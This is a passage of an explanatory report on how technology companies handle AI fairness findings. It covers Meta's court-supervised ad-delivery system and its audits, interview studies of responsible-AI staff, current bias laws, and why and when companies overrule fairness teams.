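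Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for a company of its size. More importantly, it had to build a new delivery system by December 2022. If the Justice Department judged the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the department would take Meta to court. Meta also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2022), it called discrimination in these areas "a deep-rooted problem with a long history in the U.S."

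*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Variance Reduction System works. The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Meta calculates what share of all the ads shown to these people went to each group, and uses that share as the target for the housing ad.

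Once the ad is running, Meta counts how many times it has shown the ad to each group. People state their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It then calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the differences between the target shares and the actual ones:

Variance = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|

If the target is 50 percent women and 50 percent men, but women get 38 percent of the showings and men get 62 percent, the variance is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12 percent. Meta would have to move 12 percent of all showings from men to women to reach the target.

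To do this, Meta adjusts the ad's bids. Ads compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.10, and the strongest rival ad has a total value of 0.35. For a man with an estimated action rate of 3 percent, the apartment ad's total value is 0.40, so he sees it. For a woman with a rate of 2 percent, the total value is 0.30, so she doesn't. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3 for her, the total value rises to 0.36 and she sees the ad too.

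The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the latest variance measurement and a mathematical summary of the user, but not any individual's race or gender. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid would bring the ad closer to its target. Meta adds random noise to the measurements to protect privacy.

### Did the new system work?

In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10 percent and of 5 percent. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's reports every four months. According to its first report and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta met all the targets, which had risen in the meantime. These are the figures for ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times:

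| Share of housing ads with a variance of | First target | First result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

By 2024, about one in seven of these ads still had a variance of more than 10 percent by race. If the target is an equal split, an ad can also meet the looser standard with an audience of 60 percent men and 40 percent women.

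Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both used totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse did not have user-level data from real ads, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be about a person's race before assigning them to a group. Meta used a threshold of 50 percent, which Guidehouse considered reasonable. Meta had proposed the firm and was paying it, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

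Imana and colleagues tested the system using only the access an ordinary advertiser has. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with a budget of $20 per ad, to North Carolina audiences balanced by race and gender. None of the ads was for housing, but the researchers labeled one in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10 percent for every unlabeled ad and below 10 percent for every labeled ad, with 15 of the labeled ads below 5 percent. The researchers could not see Meta's real targets, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the labeled ads. This may make the labeled ads look somewhat closer to the target than they were, but it doesn't explain why their delivery was so much more uniform.

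They also found that ads with the system switched on reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and that reaching a given number of people cost 12.02 percent more. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. Researchers call this "leveling down" because the gap narrows without anybody gaining. It may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

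The settlement has gaps. It counts how often Meta shows an ad instead of how many people see it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, explains that if 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The settlement also gives small and large ads equal weight. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19 percent of ads, as the 81 percent target for race would allow, 79 percent of all showings could fall outside the system. They had no evidence that Meta was doing this. The system also does not cover disability, national origin, or combined groups such as Black women.

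The most revealing test was of job and credit ads, which Meta had included voluntarily. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under different labels. Its audience was 43 to 44 percent Black when it was labeled as a housing ad, 55 to 60 percent when it was labeled as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 percent when it had no label. Meta apparently applied the system much more weakly where the law did not require it to meet a target. This result needs confirming with real job ads, because it comes from a single ad run three times under each label. But it is a rare comparison of the same company and technology with and without a legal obligation.

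Court oversight was set to run until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which it updated in December 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept adjusting bids since the settlement's term ended. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), a notice to software developers, introduced new audience settings for housing, job and finance ads on July 29. This shows that Meta still treated these ads as a special category a month after the term ended, but it could do so without using the Variance Reduction System.

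### Cost, publicity, law and executives

The four cases differ in the pressures that companies faced:

| Change | Cost to the product | Publicity beforehand | Legal duty | Executive support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cropping | Less uniform previews | Widespread complaints | None specific to cropping | Two executives promised a change |
| LinkedIn's ranking | No significant business effect | None known about this tool | General discrimination law | Approved for all users |
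| Face analysis | Development work, but better accuracy | A study naming the companies | None specific to gender guessing | Little public detail |
| Meta's housing ads | Higher cost per person reached, in one test | Years of investigations | Court-supervised targets | Public statement of support |

How much a change would worsen the product seems to matter most. At LinkedIn and the face-analysis companies, the fairer version performed about as well as the old one or better. Twitter dropped a convenience feature that many users disliked. Only Meta accepted a change that made its product noticeably worse for paying customers, and it did so to settle a federal lawsuit.

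Publicity came before the change in three of the cases, but the LinkedIn case shows that it isn't always necessary. It also doesn't guarantee a fix, since ProPublica and others kept finding problems with Facebook's ads for years while the company promised to fix them.

The effect of executive support is harder to assess because somebody senior approves any change that reaches all users. Every success will therefore have had executive support, whether or not that support caused it. Twitter is the best evidence, since its executives made public commitments before the study came out.

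Four cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes. Companies are also more willing to publish a success that cost nothing than an expensive one or a refusal to change the product. Many small corrections never become public, because an engineer fixes the problem before release.

### How staff persuade their companies

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners about what had worked to make responsible AI a higher priority at their companies. The interviews took place between July and September 2023 and covered 13 companies in fields such as finance, healthcare, entertainment and social media. Ten of the practitioners were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. All had influence over their company's responsible AI priorities or knew how it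 set them. The researchers sorted the answers into six kinds of motive: outside attention, regulation, the company's finances and structure, its business goals, its culture and people, and how easy the work is.

All 16 participants mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to show to colleagues, and one called this "the most effective thing". But the fear could also discourage the work. A participant at a social media company said the company was doing responsible AI work but would not make any of it visible, in case journalists criticized it for falling short.

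Nearly all the participants mentioned legal compliance as a motive. Some companies did more than the law required, either to prepare for stricter rules or to persuade regulators that they could police themselves. Five participants, however, had seen real or imagined legal rules hinder fairness work. One participant's company, for example, collected pronouns instead of gender to get around rules against collecting sensitive information.

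Much of the practical advice was about reducing the burden on product teams. One participant persuaded teams to postpone a release for a fixed number of weeks while they worked on a problem, which was easier to accept than an open-ended delay. Another offered to reduce the compliance paperwork for teams that could show they had dealt with ethical concerns. "We try not to be a gate," that participant said. "We try to be a steering wheel." Others added fairness work to changes that engineers were already making. One participant also found it easier to correct a model's output, as LinkedIn's re-ranking does, than to change how the model learns, because fewer teams have to cooperate.

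One chief executive took an interest in fairness after attending an academic conference on it. Seven participants said news of other companies cutting or mistreating their responsible AI teams had given employers a reason to set themselves apart. Hiring pauses and economic downturns discouraged responsible AI work, because staff had more to do and the work was easy to postpone.

Wang and colleagues asked about priorities and resources but did not check whether any of these tactics changed a product. A company can spend more on fairness without closing a gap. They also looked for successes, so they can't say how often the same tactic failed. Two of the three authors disclose that they worked for a company in the responsible AI business. Still, the interviews fit the four product changes well, since most of the successful arguments made inaction look expensive or action look cheap.

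### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on bias. Article 10 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk uses include targeting job ads and filtering applications, so tools like LinkedIn's and Meta's would probably count as high-risk in Europe, while photo cropping would not. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so companies decide how large a gap is acceptable.

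These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fairness teams can already cite the coming deadline, but product managers can now reply that it is a year away.

Colorado's AI law has lost more of its force. The 2024 version would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when software has influenced an important decision, explaining unfavorable outcomes and offering human review of them. These rights may expose individual mistakes, but they don't require a company to compare its results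 across groups.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use some kinds of hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and to publish a summary. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer can keep using the tool whatever the ratio is, although a low one might help someone bring a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only when the software plays a large part in the decision.

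Discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. The government's case against Meta rested partly on that theory, so a similar federal case is unlikely for now. States and private plaintiffs can still sue. Job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its screening software discriminated against them. If they win, other sellers of such software will see that they can be liable along with the employers who use it.

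Twenty-six former Meta employees have sued the company, alleging that it used AI-powered software to choose whom to lay off and that it singled out people with medical conditions, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026). Meta denies this and says people made the decisions, according to News Radio 1470's *Meta Employees Sue Alleging Discrimination In Firing* (2026). The former employees want an independent audit.

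According to Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026), proof is the hard part of a lawsuit over being fired by AI. A dismissed worker can't see how software rated colleagues, so the plaintiffs need the company's records. Companies often have to hand over internal documents during a lawsuit, so even a weak claim gives plaintiffs some leverage. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study said this process "could lead to embarrassing things being uncovered."

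## Why are fairness findings overruled?

Companies overrule fairness findings mostly because the product managers and executives who control budgets and release dates are judged on growth and shipping products. Fairness staff often join a project late and struggle to quantify the benefit of a fix. Reorganizations break up the working relationships these employees depend on, and a written finding can cause the company legal or political trouble.

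Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The review counts papers, so it doesn't show what share of companies neglect this work, and some of the remaining papers may have asked about something else. About two-thirds of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so this research describes obstacles much better than it measures how much each one matters.

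Most of the review's authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Working for a large AI company would give them a reason to play the problem down rather than exaggerate it, so their affiliation is a bigger concern for their more favorable finding, that companies now do this work more professionally. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also describes frequent pushback from leadership, but it adds little independent support because it summarizes earlier research, probably much of the same research the review covers.

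### Who makes the decision?

In most technology companies, a product manager decides whether an engineer can spend a week relabeling data or whether a release can slip. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people about how this works. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without specializing in ethics. The ethics staff said product teams were mostly agreeable and often liked their suggestions, but had a launch date to meet. If nobody had set aside money for fairness work, the staff sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for it from the project's budget.

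The researchers also spoke to a director at a large company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that fairness problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalize from, but their answers suggest that some findings never reach anyone who could accept or reject them.

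Product managers themselves describe having less power than this. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs about their use of generative AI. The interviewees saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply the standards senior leaders set, not as "gatekeepers" who make ethical decisions on their own authority. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. A finding can go unaddressed without anyone rejecting it if fairness staff think the product manager decides and the product manager thinks someone else already has. The interviewees may have understated their power, though, because people are more comfortable saying they had no authority over a bad decision.

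In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, a generative AI product team kept a feature that ethics staff considered open to misuse, which fits this explanation well. But the explanation does not fit the most publicized cases. Joel Kaplan and other executives rejected most of the plan to change Facebook's hate speech detection, and senior leaders took part in the decision to release Google's Bard. Product managers probably settle most routine disagreements, while senior leaders handle the politically or commercially sensitive ones.

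One remedy would be to give somebody the power to veto AI systems. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, held a workshop at a machine learning conference where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended a veto that no other consideration could override, available at many levels from individual employees to the board. Microsoft's list of restricted uses is a limited version of this, because it rules out some products in advance. A veto that any employee could use would also stop good products. The recommendation also came from people who had chosen to attend the workshop because they cared about responsible AI.

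### Growth and launch dates

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. One of the four researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's META team. Interviewees most often said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams had to express their results as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when these numbers had little to do with fairness. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some of them couldn't work out how to mention it in their performance reviews.

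In most of these organizations, managers acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a regulator. Staff had learned to use this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" This early study has clear limits. The researchers found participants partly by asking earlier participants to suggest others, which tends to produce people who know and agree with each other. Twenty-one of the 26 participants were in the United States, and the researchers recorded only 11 of the interviews, relying on notes for the rest. But Ali and colleagues heard much the same a few years later. Someone had once advised one of their interviewees that if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few numbers that guide everyone's work, it "would have just changed everything."

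Judging changes by total use puts small groups at a disadvantage, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a voice assistant has 10 million daily users, and 2 percent of them have an accent that it often misunderstands. A fix would increase daily use in that group by 5 percent, or 10,000 people. It would also make the assistant slightly slower, which would drive away 0.2 percent of all users, or 20,000 people. The product team's dashboard would show a net loss of 10,000 users, and the team would discard the fix. If the group made up 4 percent of users instead, the same fix would break even.

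Engineers divide their time according to the same priorities. In 2022, Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers who built recommender systems. All of them spent 10 percent or less of their working time on fairness, including meetings with the fairness team, and more than half on building and checking models. They treated a system that had stopped working as an emergency, but not one that worked worse for some people. Most were neutral about spending more time on fairness. One wanted to spend more but understood why the company put its "important" metrics first. Engineers who agree to an interview about fairness are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the typical engineer may spend even less time on it.

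Individual careers depend on launches too. A product manager told Smith and colleagues, "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." In their survey, 37 percent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. Thirty percent had tested for fairness or bias, and those who reported clear incentives were more likely to have done so. Incentives made no statistically significant difference to whether respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, which an employee can often do alone and without delaying a release.

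The survey also links committed leadership to every responsible practice it covered, but the size of the effect is easy to misread. Smith and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds that something happens with the odds that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Employees with committed leaders had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of adopting each practice. If 20 percent of employees without such leaders test for bias, their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Four times those odds is 1, or a probability of 50 percent, so employees with committed leaders would be two and a half times as likely to test for bias. The researchers write that good conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but this is also an odds ratio, so the difference in likelihood is smaller. The survey also can't show that leadership caused the higher adoption, because companies with committed leaders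 may also have more money or stricter customers. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing.

Facebook's polarization task force, with its "antigrowth" proposals, fits this mechanism almost exactly.

### Benefits that are hard to count

A company can see within days that a change has reduced clicks, but it may never see the benefit of a fairness fix, because a scandal that didn't happen leaves no data. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been an intern at a large company whose income depended on keeping people engaged. His team's job was to find evidence that would convince managers that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such evidence, and the data he would have needed was hard to get from the company's own systems.

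In companies where fairness findings are overruled, managers require much stronger proof to fix a product than to release it. They want a prediction of how much the product's harms will cost the company before they change it, though they didn't require anyone to show that it was harmless before its release.

When fairness staff showed engineers how a model performed for different groups, some asked what the threshold was, and whether 80 or 85 percent would do. There was often no legal standard or agreed answer. Some product teams also assumed that any fairness fix would make their models less accurate. An interviewee who often heard this worry said it wasn't borne out in practice, though he was defending his own work. Participants in a study by Rakova and colleagues described the opposite mistake, in which leaders expected "magic", an easy fix that might not exist.

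Some companies reward at least part of fairness work. A few recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that good documentation of how a model performs now counts toward some employees' performance targets. Documents are easier to count than the people a fix has helped, but a company that rewards only documents may end up recording fairness gaps without fixing them.

A lack of numbers can't be the only reason fairness findings are overruled, because a striking number also gives managers something specific to dispute. The researchers on the Instagram study had a clear number, but Facebook disputed their method and, according to employees, told them to stop.

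### Reviews that come late

The engineers in Yan and colleagues' study usually heard from the fairness team only after a model was running with real users. By then the team had missed months of discussion. It sometimes gave feedback on a design the engineers had already replaced, or asked them to explain abbreviations from earlier documents. The engineers were also more cautious with a live system. One said that trying a published method for reducing bias carried unknown risks, and that a big drop in the model's performance would be "a disaster".

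Unlike the fairness teams, the company lawyers joined at the start, when the engineers asked for permission to use data. The engineers found the lawyers much easier to understand. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one explained, adding that the team knew the reasons. Some of the fairness teams' advice used terms from psychology or communication that the engineers didn't know. The engineers understood and agreed with other advice but still couldn't solve the problem.

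Yan and colleagues recommend earlier meetings and a shared vocabulary. Both would probably help, but most of the interviewees could still reject the fairness team's advice, however clearly the team explained it. By contrast, engineers generally had to obey the lawyers. The researchers didn't interview any lawyers or fairness staff, who might have described these meetings differently.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to do some of the review of recommender systems late. How these systems treat people depends on what users click, which engineers can't fully predict before release. An early review could catch a bad choice of data, but not a gap in treatment that develops as users respond to the recommendations.

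An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that product teams would be much less annoyed by major suggestions if they heard them early, and wondered why teams came to review so late. Managers may put off a review because they expect it to cause delay. If so, late reviews result from the pressure to launch, as well as being a separate cause of failure. The interviewees generally had better experiences reviewing a product that was still an idea, because their suggestions could shape it before anyone had written much code.

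Microsoft staff objected to the Bing chatbot in time, about nine months before its release, but this made little visible difference. Their objections were about society as a whole, so no small early correction would have addressed them.

### Reorganizations

Fairness workers who can't give orders have to persuade, and finding out whom to persuade takes time. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees tried to learn who had the most influence on each product team, so that they would be there when he presented his results. Another tried to contact engineers often enough to get help but not so often that she annoyed them. A reorganization can undo months of this work.

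Technology companies reorganize often because managers want to shift people quickly to whatever seems most promising. The intern who searched for financial evidence had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier employees had learned. Knowing this might have kept him from repeating projects others had tried.

When a reorganization moves a fairness specialist whose influence rests on being liked and trusted by particular engineers, the specialist has to rebuild that influence with new ones, whereas a lawyer who moves to a new product keeps the authority of the legal department. Nobody has measured whether fairness staff go through more reorganizations than lawyers and security staff do.

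Microsoft refused its ethics and society team's proposals on living artists before it closed the team, so the closure can't explain the refusal. But the closure removed the people most likely to raise the matter again.

### What a written finding can expose

Plaintiffs may use a fairness report against the company that wrote it, and it isn't always clear under the law what the company should have done. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, call this the "AI fairness trap". They argue that regulators in Europe and the United States mostly don't explain in their guidance which kind of fairness should take priority when two conflict, but show little tolerance for unfairness of any kind.

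An imperfect content filter usually can't have both equal error rates and equal precision for two groups. A careful company that measures both will therefore usually have a record of a gap, whichever one it chooses to equalize, while a company that measures neither will have no such record, even though its users may be worse off.

The law can also encourage fairness work. Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of regulation leads companies to write policies, create jobs and pay for responsible AI work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take this work more seriously, especially if it came with fines. Several wanted legal standards so that they no longer had to decide alone what counted as fair, while others worried about clumsy rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data. A vague law probably discourages companies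 from looking for unfairness, but a specific legal duty to measure it, like the one in Meta's settlement over housing ads, leaves them little choice.

Political risk affects these decisions in much the same way as legal risk. The written warning to Kaplan about how "conservative partners" would react to the hate speech plan is unusually direct evidence that such concerns reached a decision-maker. It doesn't prove that they determined the outcome, since Facebook also had a substantive objection to the plan.

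Reporting a finding can also put an employee at risk. One man told Ali and colleagues that he left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he would have had to be the whistleblower, without protection, if something went wrong near a launch. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, and said the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were often the ones who felt most strongly that they had to speak up. Others protected themselves by choosing their words carefully. One who had worked on AI ethics at several companies very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and offered to help make a better product instead. This can be persuasive, but it also means that employees leave out findings they can't describe as a product flaw, so managers never have to refuse them.

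### Competition, decoupling or ethics washing?

The mechanisms above explain how a finding fails, but not whether companies intend their fairness teams to succeed. There are three main views on this.

The least sinister explanation is that fairness findings usually lose out to other demands on scarce time and money. Product teams also put off fixing old code and making apps easier for disabled people to use, and few critics conclude that they are only pretending to care about that work. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 specialists in machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. They found that competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the difficulty of winning colleagues' support led people to settle for a satisfactory result instead of an ideal one, which economists call "satisficing".

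Decoupling is a different claim, that a company's formal commitments have become disconnected from its daily work. Ali and colleagues explain the idea, which sociologists developed in the 1970s, with a school whose principal announces a plan to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. They distinguish two forms. In one, employees don't carry out the policy. In the other, they carry it out faithfully, but it has little connection with its intended result. For example, a product team might complete every fairness assessment on time while the gaps between groups stay as large as before. This second form is more likely when results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness. Both forms can occur without anyone intending them. Deng and colleagues warn that new responsible AI committees and documents could become decoupled too, as personnel departments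 did after the United States passed laws against job discrimination. Some companies set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even when they hadn't changed how they treated employees.

A company is accused of ethics washing when it uses ethics work to improve its reputation or deter regulation without changing its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes this as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding limit on what the company does. Writers use the term loosely, sometimes for any gap between a company's principles and its practice, and in that sense it means almost the same as decoupling. It is a distinct and worse accusation only if somebody at the company knew that the work would change little and wanted it mainly for show.

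Each view leads to different expectations about what an outsider with full access to a company would find:

| Evidence | Ordinary competition | Decoupling | Deliberate ethics washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fixes that the public would never notice | Product teams make most of them | It depends on who happens to know whom | Product teams make few of them |
| More money and staff for the fairness team | More gaps close | More reviews, but few more gaps close | More publicity, but few more gaps close |
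| Managers' private messages about a refusal | They compare costs and benefits | They assume that a review has dealt with the problem | They discuss appearances and expect no change |

LinkedIn's re-ranking of job candidates, which had no significant business cost and followed no known public pressure, supports the first view. The evidence from Meta's ad system is more ambiguous, because in one test the system had a much weaker effect where the company had only volunteered to use it. Meta may have been saving its advertisers money, or it may have wanted credit for a promise it didn't intend to keep in full, and an outside test of ads can't distinguish these motives.

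The interviews give decoupling more support. Ali and colleagues' participants had very different experiences across product teams, depending on the people they met. Some engineers were curious and helpful, while others said openly that they would not act on a criticism. If cost alone determined whether findings were acted on, similar fixes should have had similar results. The researchers also think decoupling describes these companies better than a simple charge of ethics washing, because staff sometimes got products changed. One of the four researchers worked at Google, but several of the findings are unflattering to the industry.

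Ethics washing is the hardest explanation to establish because it depends on what executives intended. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. Karen Hao concluded that Facebook narrowed its lab's work to bias partly to head off regulation, which the company disputes. But journalists have not described any document from Facebook, Google or Microsoft that shows an executive setting up a fairness team and expecting it to achieve nothing. A company that wanted a team only for show would also be unlikely to hire outspoken critics such as Gebru. A cynic could reply that only respected critics improve a company's reputation, and that Google forced her out once she became inconvenient. The weakness of this reply is that it is hard to refute, since it would count both hiring and dismissing a critic as evidence of the same plan.

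Competition for resources probably accounts for most routine refusals, and decoupling helps explain why companies keep paying for advice that nobody has to take. Neither explains why a company would order its researchers to stop investigating a problem. Facebook would have needed few resources to let its researchers continue studying how Instagram disabled accounts, and Google saved no engineering time by telling Gebru to withdraw a paper that was already written. Fear of what a finding might expose better explains those decisions. Executives could have that fear whether they were ethics washing or sincerely wanted fairer products.

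A company could test the first view with records it probably already has. It could compare how many fairness problems and how many security problems its product teams had fixed after 90 days, using problems that engineers had estimated would take equally long to fix. If the teams had fixed far fewer of the fairness problems, competition for engineers' time could not be the whole explanation. The company could then check whether the difference remained when it counted only security problems that created no legal risk.

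### Why nobody knows how often it happens

No one has a reliable figure for the share of fairness findings that companies overrule. The cases outsiders hear about are not a representative sample, because employees leak refusals to act on findings and companies publicize successes, so the bias can go in either direction.

Suppose staff at each of two companies recommend 100 changes. Company A accepts most of them without announcing it, and angry employees leak some of the refusals. Company B refuses most of them, keeps its secrets well and advertises the changes it makes:

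| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations refused | 20 | 80 |
| Refusals that become public | 5 (1 in 4) | 2 (1 in 40) |
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Acceptances that become public | 2 (1 in 40) | 5 (1 in 4) |
| Share of public cases that are refusals | 71% | 29% |

A reader of the news would think Company A was much worse than the other company, even though it accepted four times as many recommendations.

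Interview studies have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The people with the most serious stories may also have the most to lose by telling them. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have spoken much less often to the executives, lawyers and product managers who turn recommendations down, so most published reasons for a refusal come from the people whose advice was refused.

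The closest thing to a general figure comes from a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80 percent had made recommendations that the audited organization did not carry out. This is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor who had 49 of 50 recommendations adopted would still count among the 80 percent.

To calculate accurately how often it overrules fairness findings, a company would have to log every finding, the change that staff recommended, and what happened to that recommendation, including whether staff softened or withdrew it before anyone replied. It would also have to log the tests that managers did not allow. Otherwise, it could reduce the rate to zero by forbidding employees to measure bias.

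## When might overruling a fairness team be justified?

A company can be right to reject its fairness team's advice if the finding is probably wrong or the proposed fix would do more harm than the bias. Stopping staff from measuring the bias at all is much harder to justify, because then nobody can find out whether the refusal was right.

The case for deferring to a fairness team depends on what its members know and how the company judges them. They have often compared groups that nobody else in the company has compared. A late launch hurts them less than it hurts the product manager, and the people the product serves badly are rarely in the meeting. But fairness staff have their own interests. A team that never finds bias may struggle to keep its budget, and a large gap between groups makes a better research paper than a small one. Fairness staff also know much more about the size of a gap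 than about what the company should give up to close it.

### Doubtful findings

The simplest argument for overruling a fairness team is that its finding may be false and that acting on a false finding is expensive. Both premises are often true. Race estimates contain errors, labelers misread dialects, and a team that compares hundreds of groups will find some gaps by chance.

It doesn't follow that the company should do nothing, because ignoring a true finding is expensive too. Suppose fixing a suspected gap would cost $1 million, and the gap, if real, does $3 million worth of harm to users. A $50,000 study would settle the question. Compared with doing nothing, the expected net benefits are:

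| Chance that the gap is real | Fix it now | Check first, then fix it if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$400,000 | +$350,000 |
| 60% | +$800,000 | +$1,150,000 |
| 97% | +$1,910,000 | +$1,890,000 |

With these figures, checking first is best whenever the chance is between 2.5 and 95 percent. Doubt about a method is therefore a good reason to postpone a fix but usually a bad reason to end the research, which Facebook reportedly did with its study of Instagram.

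Real studies are slower and less conclusive than this one, and any harm to users continues while a study runs. A manager who dislikes a finding can also keep asking for one more study. The company can prevent that by agreeing in advance on which result would settle the matter.

### Remedies that hurt another group

A second argument is that a company can accept a fairness team's finding but still reject its proposed fix, because the company has obligations to all its users and a fix that helps one group may leave another worse off. Facebook gave this reason for rejecting most of its researchers' plan to change hate speech detection.

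David Brody, a lawyer at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told The Washington Post that Facebook was already favoring one group by running software that "disproportionately protected White users". He is right that the existing system was not neutral, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because women and Mexicans would still have lost some protection under the plan.

The two sides needed to settle whether the plan would reduce total harm. In an invented example, the existing software deletes 400 of every 1,000 severe attacks on the five groups the researchers wanted to prioritize and 600 of every 1,000 on everyone else, while the plan would delete 800 and 100. If both kinds of attack are equally common, then for every 1,000 of each, the plan deletes 400 more attacks on the five groups and 500 fewer on everyone else. It reduces total harm only if an average attack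 on the five groups does more than 1.25 times as much harm as an average attack on the others.

The researchers' user survey gave some evidence on this. It was a reasonable start, though the people who answered may not have been the people the posts attacked. An executive who rejected the plan because it left too many people unprotected should have been willing to look at such an estimate.

Facebook also generally preferred one set of rules for billions of users. Current and former employees told the Post that the company often dismissed policies that would help a particular group or country because they were not "scalable". Uniform rules are easier to explain and enforce, but they can protect people very unequally when some groups receive much more abuse than others.

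### Who should choose between definitions of fairness?

Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, so somebody has to decide which one to leave unequal across groups. That decision depends on whose harm matters more, which data alone can't settle. If technical training gives nobody special authority on moral questions, fairness specialists should advise on the choice but not make it.

Google's Marian Croak raised this problem in February 2021, when the company put her in charge of its responsible AI teams after Timnit Gebru's departure. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes a video in which she asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She said researchers in the field disagreed about principles and the conflict could be polarizing.

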